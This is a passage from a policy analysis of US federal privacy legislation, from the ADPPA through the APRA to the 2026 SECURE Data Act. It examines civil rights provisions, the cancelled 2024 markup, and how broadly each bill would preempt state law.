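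Deleting the civil rights provisions lost the sponsors the support of civil rights groups without winning over the bill's business opponents. The deletion had little chance of working as a concession to business. In early June, about 30 industry representatives met aides to the House Republican leaders. According to Axios' *House GOP leadership still wary of privacy bill* (2024), the aides asked whether the groups would support the APRA if they got every change they wanted except the removal of the private right of action. The groups said no. The June draft made suing harder by giving companies 60 days to fix a violation, but it kept the right to sue.

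### Does existing civil rights law suffice?

Federal laws already forbid discrimination in housing, employment and credit, where automated decisions can do the most damage. Several of them also cover disparate impact, which the APRA's ban might not have covered. A lawmaker could reasonably conclude that a second ban would add paperwork and litigation but little new protection.

Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organization that signed the June 25 letter, acknowledged that laws cover those three areas but said that agencies enforce the laws poorly and that victims find it hard to hold anyone accountable. She argued that people have hardly any protection in other areas, naming education, workplace surveillance, policing and sentencing.

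Those examples are weaker than her general point. The April draft excluded government bodies, so it would not have applied to police forces or courts. It also excluded data that employers use only for employment, which would have exempted much workplace surveillance. Schools and colleges that take federal money are already barred from discriminating by race or sex. The online shop is a better example of a gap that section 113 would have filled.

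MacCleery was more persuasive about detection. She cited a 2024 Bloomberg investigation of a hiring system based on ChatGPT, which favored different demographic groups for different jobs. For every job that the reporters examined, at least one group had a viable claim under federal employment law. The law already prohibited the discrimination, then, but a rejected applicant could not have seen the pattern without running the same tests. This is a good argument for making companies examine their algorithms, and a poor one for a new ban. (The April draft would not have helped in this case, because its exclusion of employment data extended to job applications.)

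Existing law is therefore nearly adequate as a ban on discrimination in housing, jobs and credit. It does much less to make companies check for it, and it may not cover online retail at all. The 56 groups overstated the problem when they wrote that Congress would leave everyone in America "unprotected from harmful AI technology."

### Who stopped the markup?

The coalition's claim of credit was understandable, since it had asked for a postponement on Tuesday and got one on Thursday. Several news outlets listed the civil rights groups among the bill's opponents. The Record's *As backlash mounts, data privacy bill markup is canceled* reported that observers thought the bill was in trouble because both these groups and Republican leaders opposed it. CyberScoop's *House panel abruptly cancels federal privacy bill vote* also cited opposition from both, as well as from industry.

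Aides to Republican Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Majority Whip Tom Emmer already opposed the bill at a meeting in early June, two weeks before the sponsors cut the civil rights provisions. At the time, business groups were complaining about the right to sue and about state laws that the bill would leave in force.

Lobbyists told Communications Daily's *House Speaker Silent on Privacy Bill's Potential Opposition* (2024) that Speaker Mike Johnson met McMorris Rodgers on Tuesday of the markup week and recommended that she pull the bill. Tim Walberg, a Republican on the committee, understood that Johnson would not bring it to the House floor, and thought the private right of action was the "biggest concern." IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain* summarizes a Punchbowl News report that Johnson and Scalise held a call with the committee's Republicans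 on Wednesday evening and left McMorris Rodgers out.

McMorris Rodgers's explanation fits these accounts. She told Axios (*What's next for the American Privacy Rights Act*, 2024) that she had believed at the start of the week that she had the votes to get the bill through committee. Then there "was a lot of input from leadership" to take more time, and the leaders still did not support the bill on Thursday morning. She blamed "confusion and misrepresentation" of its contents. None of her reported remarks credited the civil rights groups.

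Pallone's reaction is even harder to reconcile with the coalition's statement. Bagchi had thanked him for helping to pull the bill, but Communications Daily's *House Commerce Cancels Privacy Markup Amid GOP Tension* (2024) reported that Pallone called the Republican leaders' intervention "outrageous." Schakowsky, another cosponsor, accused the leaders of doing the bidding of large technology companies. Walberg denied that they had interfered but agreed that they had made clear they would not bring the bill to the floor as written. A Republican committee aide played down the right to sue and said "misinformation" had been the bigger problem that week.

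The civil rights groups may have helped stop the markup by making Democratic votes less certain and so leaving McMorris Rodgers more dependent on her own party. Kathy Castor, a Democrat on the committee, worried that the "politics" of the deletion could hurt a children's privacy measure attached to the bill. But the leaders would probably have stopped the markup even if the coalition had stayed silent. Restoring section 113 would not have resolved their objection to private lawsuits, and it might have led more Republicans to oppose the bill.

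The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *APRA markup cancelation is an opportunity to get privacy right* (2024), by Jordan Crenshaw, welcomed the canceled markup as a chance to change the bill's terms on state law and private lawsuits, and did not mention civil rights. The Pixel Envy blog post *The Latest Attempt at a U.S. Privacy Law Is Dead*, commenting on a WIRED report by Dell Cameron, complained that Democrats had diluted the bill to appease Republicans who killed its chances anyway.

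McMorris Rodgers promised to try again, but she was about to retire, and the bill died when the Congress ended in January 2025. Brett Guthrie succeeded her as chair. Before the markup, he had told reporters that he wanted a bill with a commitment to a floor vote. In early 2025, he and a colleague asked the public for comments on a new privacy law. Privacy Daily's *House Republicans Seek Input on Private Right of Action, AI Preemption* reported that their questions included whether to leave enforcement entirely to government agencies, which would end the individual right to sue.

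## Federal override of state privacy laws, from the 2019 demands to the SECURE Data Act

When the coalition and its allies asked for a federal floor in April 2019, they were firmest about state civil rights laws, many of which, they said, protect LGBTQ people better than federal law does. The May 2022 list repeated the demand about civil rights laws, but its only other demand about state law was that Congress preserve "important" state protections. That wording left room to bargain over state privacy laws, and by August the coalition was defending a bill that would have overridden many of them.

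### What the ADPPA and the APRA would have displaced

Both bills would have preempted state laws "covered by" their provisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025), courts read that phrase more narrowly than "related to," the usual alternative. In the leading case, *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), which arose from a death at a railroad crossing, the Supreme Court held that federal rules cover a subject only if they "substantially subsume" it. Federal speed limits therefore blocked a state-law claim that the train had been going too fast, but a federal manual on the size, color and shape of signs did not block a claim that the crossing lacked adequate warnings.

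A comprehensive privacy law covers so many subjects that even the narrower phrase would have displaced a lot of state law, so the sponsors of both bills listed exceptions. Both bills exempted state civil rights laws, general consumer protection laws, data breach notification rules, and laws on health and employee privacy. The ADPPA also preserved Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, and Californians' right to sue after a data breach. The APRA did not, although in some circumstances people could still have obtained the remedies those two laws provide. Neither list included comprehensive state privacy laws such as California's.

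### California's objection in 2022

California officials objected that the ADPPA would replace parts of their law with weaker protections and stop the state from adding stronger ones. On August 25, 2022, the coalition and 47 other groups answered in a letter to Speaker Pelosi, *Move H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022). They accepted that "some compromise is necessary" and called the bill's preemption "limited." They argued that the bill would raise protections even for Californians, because no state privacy law, including California's, had civil rights protections, bias testing, limits on advertising to children or a right for individuals to sue. They added that California's privacy agency could enforce the new law.

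The signers were right about the ban on discrimination but overstated the rest of their case. California already let people sue over some data breaches, and it required consent before a company sold the data of a 13- to 15-year-old. Virginia and Colorado already required companies to weigh the risks of some automated decisions. The signers also compared the bill only with the state laws of 2022 and did not address California's worry that Congress might leave a limit on state privacy laws in place for decades while technology changed.

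Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, said on September 1 that the bill did not guarantee the same protections as California's law, and she never scheduled a vote. California's objection was probably the main obstacle in the House. The bill might not have become law even if the House had passed it, because Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, also opposed it. The groups had warned Pelosi that failure could delay progress "for years to come," and so far they have been right.

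### Doubts about the APRA in 2024

In its April 2024 letter welcoming the APRA, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wrote that it had "concerns about preemption of existing state data privacy laws." It noted that the draft appeared to preserve state civil rights laws, and it did not ask for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

The April draft offered roughly the same civil rights protections as the ADPPA, so a weaker federal bill doesn't explain the new concern. But an override would now have displaced more state privacy law. Five states had comprehensive privacy laws when the House committee approved the ADPPA, and nearly 20 had them by mid-2024. The APRA's sponsors had also dropped the exceptions for Illinois and California. The coalition did not say whether either change had prompted its concern.

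On June 17, 2024, the ACLU and dozens of other groups sent House members the letter *Local, State, and National Advocacy Concerns with APRA's Approach to Preemption* (2024). Neither the Leadership Conference nor the Lawyers' Committee signed it. Many of the signers took no position on the APRA as a whole, so the Leadership Conference could have signed without opposing the bill. Its absence suggests that it gave state privacy law a lower priority than the civil rights provisions, about which it led its own letter eight days later.

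The June 17 signers argued that the APRA could override a law Colorado had just passed, which required impact assessments for AI used in decisions about housing, jobs and other "consequential" matters. The APRA spared state civil rights laws, but Colorado's assessments also addressed other kinds of harm. A court might have decided that the Colorado law was not a civil rights law and that the APRA, with its own rules on impact assessments, covered the subject. The coalition's long-standing demand to preserve state civil rights laws would then not have protected the state laws that most resembled section 113.

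Three days after that letter, the APRA's sponsors deleted section 113. This probably made Colorado's law safer from federal override, since it would be hard to argue that a federal law with no rules on assessing algorithms covered that subject. Although the deletion removed a national protection, it may have left states freer to write their own.

### The SECURE Data Act

The House Republicans' request for comments in early 2025 also covered preemption. The Leadership Conference's *Response to House Energy & Commerce Committee Privacy Working Group Request* mostly repeated text from the June 2024 letter about section 113, including its request to postpone a markup that had never taken place. The coalition added that its position "remains the same" but did not mention state law.

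John Joyce, who led the Republican working group, and eight colleagues introduced the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on April 21, 2026. Section 15 would bar states from keeping or enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act," and it lists no exceptions. The Supreme Court has called similar wording in other statutes "deliberately expansive." Under such wording, a state law is generally preempted if it refers to the federal subject or has a connection with it, unless the link is remote.

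| | ADPPA (2022) | APRA (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those "covered by" the bill | Those "covered by" the bill | Those that "relate to" the bill |
| Civil rights laws | Spared | Spared | No exception |
| General consumer protection laws | Spared | Spared | No exception |
| Laws on data breach notices, health privacy and employee privacy | Spared | Spared | No exception |
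| Illinois's biometric law and California's right to sue after a breach | Spared | Not spared, though some remedies survived | No exception |

The bill's "Civil rights" section, 3(c), adds little. It prohibits companies from processing personal data in ways that already violate federal laws against discrimination. The online shop that charges women more would still break no federal rule. The bill bars the FTC from enforcing this section and requires it to refer complaints to whichever agency can act on them. State attorneys general could apparently use the section to enforce federal civil rights laws, since the bill lets them sue over any violation and makes no exception for section 3(c). They would first have to give the company 45 days to fix the problem. Individuals could not sue under the bill.

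Section 3(c) could weaken civil rights protection by widening the override of state law. Once a federal privacy law contained a rule on discrimination, a company could argue that a state ban on discriminatory uses of data "relates to" that rule. If a state prohibited the shop from charging women more, the shop could raise this defense, which the ADPPA and the APRA would have denied it. A court might well reject the argument when the state law is a general civil rights code, because such a code has only a weak link to data privacy. It would be more likely to accept the argument when the state law is specifically about algorithms.

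The bill also gives people a right to opt out of "profiling," meaning fully automated analysis of their personal data, but it is much narrower than the right in the April 2024 APRA draft. It applies only to decisions that deny someone health care, a rental home or a job, and only if no human takes part. A landlord who glanced at a tenant's computer-generated score before rejecting the application would not have to offer an opt-out. The right may not help many job seekers, because the bill's definition of a consumer excludes people acting "in a commercial or employment context."

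The list omits decisions about credit, and the bill entirely exempts financial institutions subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a companion bill, the GUARD Financial Data Act, that would regulate those institutions separately and also preempt state privacy laws.

### The coalition's objections

Lau and colleagues report that Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, vice president of the coalition's technology center, criticized the bill soon after its release. She said its civil rights provisions were superficial and warned that it would block states from preventing discrimination by software used in hiring and tenant screening.

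She set out the full case in *Leadership Conference Letter to Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee* (2026), written for a hearing on June 3. The center's main privacy complaint was that the bill relied on "notice and consent," in which a company discloses what it does with data and users accept or refuse. The center wrote that the bill "fails to include restrictions on data collection and use." That is not literally true, because section 3 limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes a company discloses, but the company chooses those purposes and could loosen the limit by writing a broader privacy policy. *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026) made much the same criticism for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had signed the 2022 letter to Pelosi.

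The center also warned that companies could pressure people into consenting, noting that the bill had no ban on "dark patterns," designs that steer users toward a choice. The bill does require consent to be "freely given," which would give an attorney general some basis for challenging such designs. The center had a stronger case when it objected that companies could offer better service to people who hand over more data. The bill forbids companies from penalizing customers who exercise their privacy rights, but it allows different prices and quality in voluntary loyalty and "premium features" programs.

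The center wrote that the bill, unlike its bipartisan predecessors, "will allow algorithmic discrimination." This was an overstatement. Federal law would still prohibit discrimination in housing, employment and credit, and the center did not mention section 3(c). More accurately, the bill would not require companies to look for discrimination, since it drops both the annual assessments and the evaluations before deployment. The center would have had a stronger case if its letter had mentioned that the bill contains no private right of action, which the coalition had demanded in 2019, 2022 and 2023.

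The center's last objection was that the bill would override stronger state laws and "leave people worse off." That is probably true in California, but people in states without a privacy law would gain rights to see, correct and delete their data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*, the bill most resembles the narrower state laws, so residents of states with such laws might notice little difference in their basic rights.

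### One national standard or a floor?

More than 50 business associations endorsed the bill in a joint statement published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). They included the Software & Information Industry Association, which had objected to parts of the APRA in June 2024. The associations argued that a "confusing patchwork" of state laws harms consumers and small businesses. In its *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, the Chamber added that more than 2,500 state lawmakers from both parties had supported the approach the bill builds on.

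The bill's sponsors made similar points. Joyce told reporters that companies were "playing whack-a-mole" with state rules even though data crosses state lines, according to Roll Call's *GOP data privacy bill tries again to set national standard*. Supporters complained that California could in effect set rules for companies nationwide. At the June hearing, subcommittee chair Gus Bilirakis said 22 states had privacy laws and people elsewhere went without protection, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

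Bilirakis's point about unprotected states is a good reason to pass a federal law but not to impose a ceiling, because a floor would protect the same people. The cost of complying with different state rules is a better argument for a ceiling, though it is hard to know how large that cost is. The Congressional Research Service found that the 19 comprehensive state laws it examined in 2025 gave consumers similar rights, which suggests that a company could meet most of them with one system. If so, the savings from a single standard would come mainly from removing the stricter rules in a few states, which are the rules privacy advocates most want to keep.

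Sixteen state attorneys general and two other state regulators argued for a federal floor on June 2, in *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), saying that a ceiling would freeze the law until Congress acted again. In 2013, for example, California was able to extend its medical privacy law to software such as fitness apps that store a diagnosis because the federal health privacy law lets states go further. The groups that criticized the APRA's preemption in June 2024 had drawn a parallel with federal civil rights laws, which Congress had allowed states to go beyond for more than six decades. Accepting a ceiling in 2022 was therefore unusual for a civil rights coalition.

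The regulators also said that people would immediately lose existing protections. Twelve states require companies to honor a browser signal that opts a user out of data sales everywhere, but the bill only orders a study of such tools. The regulators warned that the phrase "relates to" might let the bill override data broker registries, long-standing rights to sue for invasion of privacy, and laws that hide judges' home addresses. A court might reject some of these worst-case readings. IAPP's *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill* gives a more cautious estimate, that the bill would probably preempt state consumer privacy laws and data broker registries, and possibly some laws on particular industries. Frank Pallone went further at the hearing, saying that the bill would invalidate state laws on wiretapping, data breaches and civil rights.

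LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) showed no formal action on the bill between its referral to two House committees in April and late August. Ruth Whittaker of Third Way, a center-left think tank, told Roll Call in May that the bill's chances of becoming law in this Congress were "pretty low." It will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### State AI laws

The coalition faced the same question in 2025, when Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the idea, and supporters then failed to attach it to the annual defense bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state and local AI laws, and The Leadership Conference (2025) denounced it the same day. In the Lawyers' Committee's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order*, the coalition's president, Maya Wiley, said it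 could "never support a ban on local protections" while federal safeguards were missing. This implied that the coalition might accept some override if Congress first enacted strong safeguards, a position close to the bargain it had made over the ADPPA.

### Has the position "remained consistent"?

In its June 2026 letter, The Leadership Conference wrote that its position "has remained consistent" over five years of advising the committee. It defined that position narrowly, saying that Congress should pass a federal privacy law and that the law must protect civil rights. The statement is accurate by that definition. The coalition supported the ADPPA, welcomed the first APRA draft, and opposed the June 2024 draft and the SECURE Data Act. Its view of each bill matched the strength of the bill's civil rights provisions. It also consistently wanted state civil rights laws to remain in force.

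The Leadership Conference's position on state privacy laws changed. In 2019, it wanted federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. In August 2022, it accepted a compromise that would have overridden some stronger state laws. It expressed concern about a similar provision in April 2024, and in June 2026 it told Congress not to "weaken stronger state protections." Only the 2019 demand falls outside the five-year period.

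The differences between the bills explain most of the shift from 2022 to 2026. The ADPPA would have overridden state law with many exceptions, but in return it would have created a new ban on discrimination, let individuals sue over violations of that ban, and required companies to assess their algorithms. The SECURE Data Act overrides more state law and includes none of those protections, so an organization could oppose it after supporting the ADPPA without changing its principles.

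That explanation does not fit the April 2024 letter, since the APRA was then about as strong on civil rights as the ADPPA. Nor does it fit The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), which the coalition and 29 other groups sent on July 16. The groups asked for bias testing, independent audits, a private right of action and a statutory ban on disparate impact, which the 2022 list did not include. But they also wanted "the exclusion of any preemption language." For AI legislation, at least, the coalition was no longer offering to accept an override of state laws in exchange for strong federal rules. The most likely reason is that states had by then begun to regulate algorithms themselves, so an override would displace more state law than it would have in 2022.

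On August 5 the coalition's technology center and seven other groups responded to a Senate committee's markup of several technology bills in *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (The Leadership Conference, 2026). They welcomed new privacy protections for people under 18 but called the session a "missed opportunity" because the bills did nothing about discrimination by AI. They also asked for "a national standard" without saying whether they meant a federal floor, which would be consistent with the July letter, or a ceiling, which is how business groups use the phrase.
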